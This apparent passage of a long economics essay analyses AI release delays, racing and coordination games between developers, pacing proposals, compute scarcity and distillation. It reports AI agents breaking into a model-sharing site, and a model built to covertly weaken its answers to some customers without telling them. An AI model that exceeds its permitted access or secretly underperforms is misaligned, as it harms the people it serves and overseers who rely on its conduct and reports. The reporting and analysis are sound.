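For a model that would have earned $5 billion over its life, a four-week delay costs about $1.2 billion in the constant market and $420 million in the fastest-growing one. The delay takes a smaller share of income in a growing market because more of that income comes late in the model's life, when a delayed model is also on sale.

The middle column is probably the most realistic for a large developer. Growth of 1.5 log points means revenue multiplies by about 4.5 in a year. Anthropic grew much faster than that in early 2026. R&D World reports that its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to roughly $47 billion in late May. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that its revenue then grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, a rate close to 1.5 log points a year. Some of Anthropic's growth came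 from winning other developers' customers, so the market as a whole may have grown more slowly.

The table leaves out the extra income that the developer's older model earns during a delay, when some customers who would have moved to the new version keep paying for the old one. If a third of the new model's income would have come from such customers, a four-week delay in a constant market costs 16% instead of 24%. The table also leaves out any work on the new model during the delay. A developer that uses the time to improve the model can recover part of the loss.

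The measured rate probably overstates the loss for most developers, because OpenRouter's customers, mainly companies that build coding tools and other agents, switch more easily than most. The data excludes large companies with negotiated contracts, which are slower to move because of switching costs. It also excludes the developers' own consumer apps. When OpenAI puts a new model into ChatGPT, use of the old one collapses, but the subscribers stay and pay the same fee. If a model is late, OpenAI loses only the subscribers who leave for a rival, or don't sign up, in the meantime.

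A loss this large also requires rivals to keep improving their models. By the same formula, a developer with 27% of the market would lose about 87% of its share within a year if it alone stopped releasing new versions. If every developer of closed models stopped improving them, each would still lose about 41%, because customers would move to open-weight models. The 41% figure assumes that open-weight models would keep improving just as fast without stronger closed models to learn from, which is doubtful for those trained on closed models' answers.

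Open-weight models also limit how long a developer can delay a release and still have an advantage to sell. Within a week of Anthropic's release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5, which many people on social media called a cheaper alternative. In Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts the usual gap between the best closed and open models at three to six months. Zhang and colleagues report a similar gap. By the spring of 2026, the best open model was 0.39 standard deviations behind the frontier, or about four and a half months of progress, down from 0.76 two years earlier.

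The price of any given ability also keeps falling. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance on five sets of tests has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. A model released three months late therefore competes with others that do the same work for about half what it would have cost on the planned release date. The table already includes much of this loss, because the model versions it is based on mostly kept their prices and lost customers to better offers.

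### Whether sales repay the training

Zhang and colleagues' figures support Ball's claim that most of the income comes early. Developers typically announce a version's retirement eleven months after its release, and by then it has earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter. They keep serving it for about five months after the announcement.

A version's life is so short that it has to sell very well immediately. If the market grows by 1 to 1.5 log points a year, a version's lifetime revenue equals about six to eight months of sales at the rate it reached just after launch. At a profit of 60 cents per dollar of revenue, a model that cost $1 billion to train must be selling at a rate of $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion a year within about a month of its release to recover that cost.

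Many versions seem to earn back the cost of training, if training means only the final run. Zhang and colleagues compared estimated lifetime profit with the estimated cost of that run for ten closed models. The median version earned 2.6 times the cost, with a range from a tenth of it to 28 times. But OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on computing for research in 2025 as on the final runs of the models they released that year. *Can AI companies become profitable*, by the research group Epoch AI, includes research spending in its analysis of GPT-5, which OpenAI replaced after four months. It concludes that GPT-5 probably did not bring in enough gross profit to cover even the research and development of the four months before its release.

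These figures are consistent with Ball's claim that developers recover a large part of the cost in the first months. A developer might still survive a delay that makes one model lose money, because much of the research spending pays for data, methods and infrastructure that it uses again in its next model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this inherited ability loses 40% to 50% of its value in a year, compared with 96% for a single version.

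### Why developers take turns to release

A developer chooses its release date with its rivals' dates in mind. Zhang and colleagues simulate this in an appendix as a game between two identical developers whose research advances at the same steady pace. Each month, each developer either pays a fixed cost to release a version containing all its progress so far, or waits while its current version falls another month behind. Its profit depends on its share of the market, which is

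s₁ = e^(b·k₁) / (A + e^(b·k₁) + e^(b·k₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the capabilities of the two developers' current versions, b is again 2.74, and A stands for the appeal of the alternatives, such as open-weight models.

As long as a developer has less than half the market, each further step ahead adds more market share than the last. If three developers have 27% each, one that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead, about three and a half months of progress, rises to 46%, while one that falls the same distance behind drops to 14%. A developer that spends half its time ahead and half behind therefore averages 30%, more than the 27% it would have by staying level. This means it gains little from matching its rival with small improvements and does better to save them up and overtake in one release.

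In the simulation, the two developers never release in the same month. When a release costs 0.6% of a year's market revenue, each developer releases a new version two months after its rival's last one, and the lead changes hands eight times a year. At costs between 1% and 3%, the game has no stable pattern because each developer's best reply to the other keeps changing.

Zhang and colleagues also worked out what two developers would do as a cartel, choosing their release dates together to maximize their joint profit. They compared both outcomes with the choice of a planner who counts customers' gains as well as developers' profits.

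| Release cost, as % of yearly market revenue | Releases a year by each competitor | By each member of a cartel | By each developer under a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 |

The cartel releases new versions less often than competing developers do because part of what a developer earns from a release is profit taken from its rival, and a cartel gains nothing by moving profit between its members. The planner releases more often than competing developers do because customers get more from a better model than they pay for it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the profit taken from rivals is about three quarters as large as the benefit customers don't pay for, so competition produces fewer releases than the planner would choose.

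That sum leaves out harm to anyone who is neither a developer nor a customer, such as a hospital that criminals attack with the model's help. Harm from every release would have the same effect as a higher release cost. If a release costs 0.6% of a year's market revenue, competitors release four times a year and the planner twelve. If each release also did harm worth 3.4% of that revenue, the total cost would be 4%, and the planner would choose four releases too. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in more than $100 billion a year, so this would be about $3.5 billion of harm per release. If the harm were greater, competitors could be releasing too often. These amounts are only illustrative, since the game has two developers and the harm is made up, but the case for faster release depends on how dangerous the models are.

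Real developers' releases follow one another even more closely than those of the simulated developers. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's frontier versions arrived a median of one week after a rival's. Nobody can train a frontier model in a week, so if Anthropic was responding to its rivals, it must have had the models nearly ready. The dates may also be close together by chance, given how many models came out.

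### Does one developer come to dominate?

Delay would be far more dangerous if the market tipped, meaning that the leader's revenue funded a longer lead until nobody could catch up. OpenRouter's data show a strong leader but no tipping. Anthropic had the largest revenue in 106 of the 116 weeks up to May 2026, with a share between a third and two thirds. But first place changed hands eleven times, and three developers each had more than 5% of revenue throughout the final year.

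Anthropic stayed in front by replacing its models, and released 8 of the 30 frontier versions that appeared in those weeks. Zhang and colleagues also followed 22 developers after releases that moved them sharply up relative to the leaders. Their average technical advantage was 0.51 standard deviations at first, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. The extra revenue did not measurably decline within the year, since customers moved on to the same developer's later versions. The revenue estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that a developer can lose much of its technical lead before it loses the customers that lead attracted.

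The lead among ordinary business customers has also changed. Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI had entered that market first and had far more users overall.

A few months later, Anthropic struggled in turn. Mowshowitz calls its 45% growth in the third quarter disappointing and blames it mainly on its models becoming less attractive than OpenAI's and on customers' objections to its rules on keeping their data. If that is right, falling behind for a quarter slowed Anthropic's growth, but its revenue still rose by more than $5 billion.

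## Why is it hard for one developer to hold back alone?

A frontier model loses most of its revenue to rivals' newer models, so a delay costs a developer much less if its rivals delay too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh open with this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), their mathematical study of why such agreements are hard.

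### Release now or wait

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each finished a model that is good at finding security flaws. Each can release it now or wait twelve weeks while software companies repair the worst flaws. If both release now, each earns $5 billion over the model's life. If only one releases now, it earns $7 billion and the other earns $3 billion. That is 40% less than if both had released now, close to the 39% loss estimated earlier for a twelve-week delay in a fast-growing market. If both wait, each earns $4.8 billion, because neither loses customers to the other.

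An early release may also lead to a serious attack, after which both developers would face lawsuits, new laws and frightened customers. Let H be the expected cost of this to each developer. Attackers need only one model, so H is the same whether one developer releases early or both do. If H is $1 billion, the profits in billions of dollars are as follows.

| | B releases now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
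| **A releases now** | A 4, B 4 | A 6, B 2 |
| **A waits** | A 2, B 6 | A 4.8, B 4.8 |

Developer A earns more by releasing now, whatever developer B does. If B waits, A earns 6 by releasing instead of 4.8 by waiting, and if B releases, A earns 4 instead of 2. B faces the same choice, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both release and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 4.8 if both had waited.

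If H is $3 billion, the game changes.

| | B releases now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases now** | A 2, B 2 | A 4, B 0 |
| **A waits** | A 0, B 4 | A 4.8, B 4.8 |

A now prefers to wait if B waits, but still prefers to release if B releases. This is a coordination game, in which each developer would wait if it were sure enough of the other. If q is the probability that B waits, A should wait when

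q ≥ 2 / (H − 0.2).

If H is $3 billion, A has to be at least 71% sure that B will hold back too, while 20% is enough if H is $10 billion. In this example, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when H is between $0.2 billion and $2.2 billion, and a coordination game when H is above $2.2 billion. Below $0.2 billion, both developers are better off releasing immediately.

But if A is certain that B will release, the size of H makes no difference. A suffers the harm either way, and earns another $2 billion by releasing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that competitors race to build AI as capable as people "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". This assumes that a second release adds no danger. If A's own release would add more than $2 billion to its expected losses, A should wait even when B does not.

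H also includes only the developers' own losses. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a developer went bankrupt, its victims would bear the losses it couldn't pay for, so developers can be in a prisoner's dilemma even when the total harm is enormous.

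### Repeated games and hidden progress

Developers face this choice again with every new model, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Suppose H is $1 billion and each developer waits every round until the other fails to, then never waits again. The first developer to stop waiting gains $1.2 billion once, then loses $0.8 billion in every later round because its rival stops too. Stopping doesn't pay if the developer values a dollar of next round's profit at 60 cents or more today. With new models every few months, most financially healthy companies would value it that highly. A company might not if it fears bankruptcy or expects the next model to decide the race permanently.

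The 60% figure applies only if the rival notices immediately. Everyone can see a release, but outsiders can't easily see a training run or a model that a developer uses only internally. If a developer could cheat for four rounds before its rival found out, it would have to value each round at at least 88% of the one before.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how hidden progress affects a race between two firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from a standstill to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. Whenever the more capable AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

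If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels either outcome is possible, as in the coordination game. Starting level with each other and with safety research, both firms are better off pacing than racing when the disaster rate is at least

(1 − g) × (α − β),

where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If racing would make both firms' profits grow at 50% a year and safety research can keep up with 60% of full speed, pacing costs them 20 percentage points of growth. It is worth that only if racing carries a disaster rate of at least 20% a year. The threshold is so high because the firms count only their own profits, and it would be lower if they also cared about other people's losses. Hidden progress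 makes pacing harder to sustain, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

*Racing to Ruin* models a simpler race in which a firm that stops can't restart. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by the time the chance of disaster added by another step exceeds the percentage it would add to profits. If they find out slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. When each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, low trust leads both to race to disaster, while high trust makes that very unlikely. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped.

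A third developer makes it harder for each one to be sure that the others will wait. If A has to be 71% sure that nobody else will release, and its rivals decide independently, each rival must be 85% likely to wait when there are two of them and 92% likely when there are four. One rival with little to lose from an attack may be enough to make everyone release. But Fudenberg and Koh note that their result for instant observation extends to more than two firms. The last firm still developing would choose to stop, so the one before it can safely stop too, and so on back to the first.

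### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

In an older model, developers are safer when they know less about each other. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

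A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The reduction also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

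s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

The risk of disaster rises when teams know more. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 2, which means the largest possible difference in capability matters twice as much as the choice between full precautions and none.

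| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When every team knows how capable all the teams are, the most capable team always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If the second team is close behind, the leader takes almost none. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, can't match their precautions to their lead.

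There are exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capabilities than knowing only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. If μ is 4, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams cut precautions in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

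The two sets of models give different results about information because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' older model choose once and can't respond to one another, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's can see a rival stop and then stop too. Information about rivals increases the danger when developers can use it only to judge how close the race is, and reduces the danger when they can use it to check each other's restraint. The older model also assumes that one winner takes everything, which has not happened so far in the market for AI models.

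### "If we wait, someone less careful will release"

A developer may accept that its model is dangerous but still argue for releasing it, because a less careful rival would soon release something similar. By this reasoning, waiting would give up income and influence without making anyone safer. This replacement argument depends on how long the developer's lead is and whether its own release would speed up its rivals.

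Suppose a careful developer has a model ready, and a careless rival will have an equally capable one in twenty weeks. If the careful developer waits, companies have those twenty weeks to repair their software before either model is public. If it releases now, they lose that time, and the careless model could also arrive eight weeks sooner because the release spurs the rival to work faster. Waiting would help much less if the rival were only one week behind and certain to release anyway.

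A developer's lead over other closed developers is often only a few weeks, which supports the replacement argument. The best open-weight models lag by months, so a developer may have longer before anyone can download an equivalent. A careful release may win ordinary customers away from a careless one, but it does little to prevent crime because attackers can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

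A release can speed up rivals by showing them what is possible, giving them outputs to train on and persuading their investors to spend more. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) acknowledges that supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer can't treat its rivals' release dates as fixed when it sets its own.

A leader might also be able to persuade a rival to hold back. Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader. They find that when being first is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. The shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its word.

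The events of 2022 support both the replacement argument and the objection to it. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude that summer and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. Google had demonstrated its chatbot LaMDA in 2021 but let only a limited number of people try it, in part because false answers could damage the company's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the arrival of a popular chatbot by a few months at most.

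ChatGPT then quickly drew its rivals into the market. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and in March Anthropic released Claude and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public. Google had been cautious for well over a year, but it abandoned much of that caution in four months. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had worried that rivals would release chatbots first. Anthropic's decision to wait could not reassure them because they could not know how long it would last.

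### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers have made their safety policies conditional on what rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists the safeguards the company requires for dangerous abilities. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm the release first, announce any change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, a careless release by another developer could lower OpenAI's standards.

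In the 2023 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic pledged not to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay in another newsletter, describes the replacement as nonbinding goals for Anthropic and recommendations for the industry. The policy now calls for a pause only if Anthropic leads the field and there is a material risk of catastrophe.

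Under its new policy, Anthropic will hold back a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*).

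The condition makes sense under the replacement argument, because only a developer with a long lead can gain time by waiting. But Anthropic judges the length of its own lead, and it has a financial reason to judge it short.

### Asking everyone to slow down

In June 2026, three days after filing to go public, Anthropic said it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", in a passage quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. OpenAI argued the same week that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" should set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

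In July, employees of the leading developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, but the signatories did not promise to slow down themselves. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An early version listed 1,171 signatories, and a later copy listed 1,386.

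John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In a coordination game, such common knowledge could change what developers do. Each may be willing to wait, but will release anyway if it doesn't know that the others are willing too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the statement would change nothing by itself, because each developer would still gain by releasing while the others waited.

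Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said OpenAI had paused its own training after its agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face that month. So a developer may pause training without waiting for its rivals when the danger comes from its own systems and it would bear much of the blame.

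Amodei (2026) made a more detailed proposal on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower improvement of AI models and setting out three steps.

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees | Each developer; Anthropic committed to this alone |
| Agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress | Developers in democratic countries, with government support |
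| Seek agreement with authoritarian governments | The United States and other democracies |

The evaluators would check how a developer trains its models as well as the finished products. This would reveal some of the developer's internal progress, and Fudenberg and Koh find that cooperation suffers greatly when firms can hide such progress. The second step would need government help partly because competition law may forbid such agreements, and Amodei wanted a waiver from it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

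Altman replied the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops AI, voiced support. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their replies made cooperation somewhat more credible, but OpenAI's only specific commitment was to admit evaluators.

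Anthropic took a similar position in its prospectus, published six weeks later. Mowshowitz's reading is that Anthropic will admit evaluators regardless of what its rivals do, but considers the other forms of pacing useless unless the whole industry joins in. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not build AI that improves AI, the development Amodei most wants to slow.

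Anthropic has some legal freedom to give up profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty doesn't specify how much profit to give up. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments also limit how much it can afford to give up. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts them at about $895 billion by early November.

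In late November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he also disclosed in the essay that the company had delayed training. But Amodei still considered it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development altogether.

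### Are these appeals self-interested?

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that commercial pressure is dangerous but does not think the industry should regulate itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya was harsher, accusing Amodei of trying to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

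Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on its design. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, the leader may pause while the follower keeps developing at full speed until it catches up. Under a rule like that, Anthropic would lose its lead. An equal speed limit would preserve that lead and make it harder for newcomers to catch up. In his first essay, Amodei says coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is closer to the equal limit.

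In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while trying to build it first. The prospectus supports the claim that Anthropic is trying to build it first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's racing leads other developers to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues that a leader has more power to pull other companies towards safer practices.

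A developer can sincerely ask for a slowdown and still race. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a developer that wants everyone to wait will release its model if it expects the others to release theirs. But a developer that cares only about profit would also race while asking for a slowdown, so the request is weak evidence of motive. Actions that cost a developer money while its rivals carry on are better evidence. The training delay may be one, depending on how long it lasted and how much income the developer lost.

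### Do customers reward safety?

If customers preferred safer developers, a developer could benefit from holding back even if its rivals did not. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices to compete for staff and customers. His main evidence concerns staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He reports a similar effect among customers only "sometimes".

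Anthropic's commercial success fits this account, since it overtook OpenAI in number of business customers while presenting itself as the more cautious company. But its models were also very good at programming, and nobody has separated the two effects. At least one of its safety measures, keeping customers' data to check for misuse, also seems to have lost it sales.

Customers have more reason to pay for some kinds of safety than for others. A bank benefits directly from a model that doesn't leak its records or delete its files, but it gains much less from safeguards that stop someone else from using the model to attack a hospital.

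The US government punished Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump announced in February 2026 that he had told every federal agency to give up Anthropic's products. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere.

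## When does limiting access make more money?

Developers sometimes have a financial reason to turn customers away, even if a model is harmless and rivals keep selling theirs. Computing power may be scarce, rivals may copy what they can buy, a few customers may pay a great deal to be first, or the model may be worth more to the developer's own researchers than to customers. The gain has to outweigh the lost sales. By the earlier estimate, a twelve-week delay in a fast-growing market costs about 39% of what a model would earn over its life.

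### When computers are scarce

Most companies welcome any customer who pays more than it costs to serve them, but a developer whose chips are all busy can't, because each new request displaces another. Leicht's *Cut Off* calls access to a frontier model a zero-sum game for this reason. The developer then has to compare how much customers pay for each hour of computing. A new model can earn less per hour than an old one because it often needs more computing for each token.

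Suppose a developer's chips can produce 100 trillion tokens a month with its old model, which sells for $10 per million. The new model needs five times as much computing per token, so the same chips could produce only 20 trillion. Engineering firms want 8 trillion tokens of the new model and would pay up to $100 per million. Banks want 6 trillion and would pay up to $60. Everyone else wants far more than the chips can supply, but would pay at most $30. Customers for the old model will take whatever capacity is left.

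| How the developer sells | Monthly income |
|---|---|
| New model to everyone at $30 | $600 million |
| Old model only | $1,000 million |
| New model at $60, old model on the remaining chips | $1,140 million |
| New model at $100, old model on the remaining chips | $1,400 million |
| New model at $100 to engineering firms and $60 to banks, old model on the remaining chips | $1,460 million |

Releasing the new model to everyone at a low price is the worst choice here, earning even less than not releasing it at all. Since the new model uses five times the computing, it is worth selling only to customers who pay more than $50, five times the old price. The developer hardly needs a list of approved users to find them, because offering the model to anyone for $100 brings in 96% of the highest income in the table. A list helps more when the developer can't raise prices, for example because it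 has sold flat-fee subscriptions, or when it wants to favour a small customer that may grow.

AI developers were short of computing capacity in 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. Revenue at the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). Rents for four-year-old Nvidia chips rose when they would normally have fallen. Anthropic had frequent outages, and its attempts to free capacity accidentally made its coding tool, Claude Code, less capable on at least three occasions, once for more than a month.

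Anthropic rented computers from a competitor, SpaceX's xAI division. PitchBook (2026) describes a contract for more than 220,000 chips at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can end with 90 days' notice. By November, Anthropic had two agreements with SpaceX that would cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was delivered, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about 30% of its revenue, on short-term computing, which costs more than capacity booked years ahead.

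These purchases weaken the argument that developers restrict access because computing is scarce. An analyst explains in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that a developer short of chips can limit usage, delay new customers or buy expensive computing elsewhere. Anthropic tightened its usage limits and bought the expensive computing. It evidently expected that serving more demand would be worth the extra cost, although some of the new chips may have gone to research. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also plans to set up its own data centres.

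A shortage of chips explains high prices and usage caps better than it explains lists of approved users. It could still justify holding a model back for some weeks until new chips arrive. Leicht expects the shortage to return with each generation of models, because the best models keep getting more expensive to run even as the cost of last year's abilities falls sharply.

### When rivals can copy the answers

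A rival can buy access to a strong model, send it many tasks and record the answers. The rival then discards answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run, and trains its own model to predict the rest token by token. The industry calls this distillation. The strong model's developer may have needed months of trial and error to teach it to solve such tasks, while the rival starts from finished solutions.

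A developer needs surprisingly few tokens of a model's output to copy it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that researchers have distilled R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, with about 4 billion tokens. It also reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Even at the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic now charges for text from Mythos 5.2, 100 billion tokens would bring in only $4 million.

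The table shows the results of training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
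| Small student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small student nearly matches its teacher on the easier mathematics but falls far behind in science. On GPQA, where guessing among four options would score 25%, the smallest student has learned very little. A developer that copies a model and tests the copy only on mathematics could easily overestimate how much it had copied.

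Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of ability with several times less computing. It doubts this is enough for the poorer developers to catch up. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Open access makes copying more likely because a copier needs only one unvetted account. If the copier publishes its model's weights, customers who never copied anything can also leave for a cheap imitation.

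Restricting access makes more money when it prevents more losses from copying than it causes in lost sales. Suppose a model would earn $5 billion and copying would reduce that by 10%, or $500 million. If the developer sells only to approved customers, who would have provided 60% of the $5 billion, it loses $2 billion to save $500 million. An identity check that stops the copier but drives away 5% of sales loses only $250 million, which leaves the developer $250 million better off. Leicht expects stricter checks of this kind, and notes that many employees of frontier developers think better monitoring would solve the problem.

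It is hard to say how much of the followers' success comes from distillation. Leicht puts followers such as DeepSeek six to nine months behind the frontier and argues that developers can't earn back their research costs if someone copies each model within six months. Stratechery likewise says that open models, mainly from China, quickly distil and commoditise the leading ones. But followers can also work out a new method for themselves once they know it is possible. Epoch AI reports that after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training computation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

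Followers still have to do much of the training themselves, because a model that works through long tasks usually has to learn from its own mistakes, and a collection of someone else's answers is a poor substitute.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer that stopped improving its models would lose about 87% of its share in a year, but only 41% if its closed rivals stopped too. The 41% is a rough upper limit on the loss from copying by makers of open models, because part of it is due to those companies' own research. Most of the danger to a leading developer comes from other leading developers, who can build strong models without copying its answers.

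### Limits on building rival models

Rivals can also use a model to write their training software or help design their chips. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it tried to enforce this rule through the model itself, according to a passage of the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) quoted in Stratechery. Anthropic would detect requests aimed at building frontier language models and, without telling the customer, make Fable less effective at answering them, for instance by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal calculations.

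Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Losing that share of all its sales in the second quarter of 2026 would have cost it about $3.5 million out of $11.6 billion. The company gave safety as its reason, saying it did not want to speed up other developers who might build similarly dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Slowing down rivals would have helped Anthropic commercially whatever its motive.

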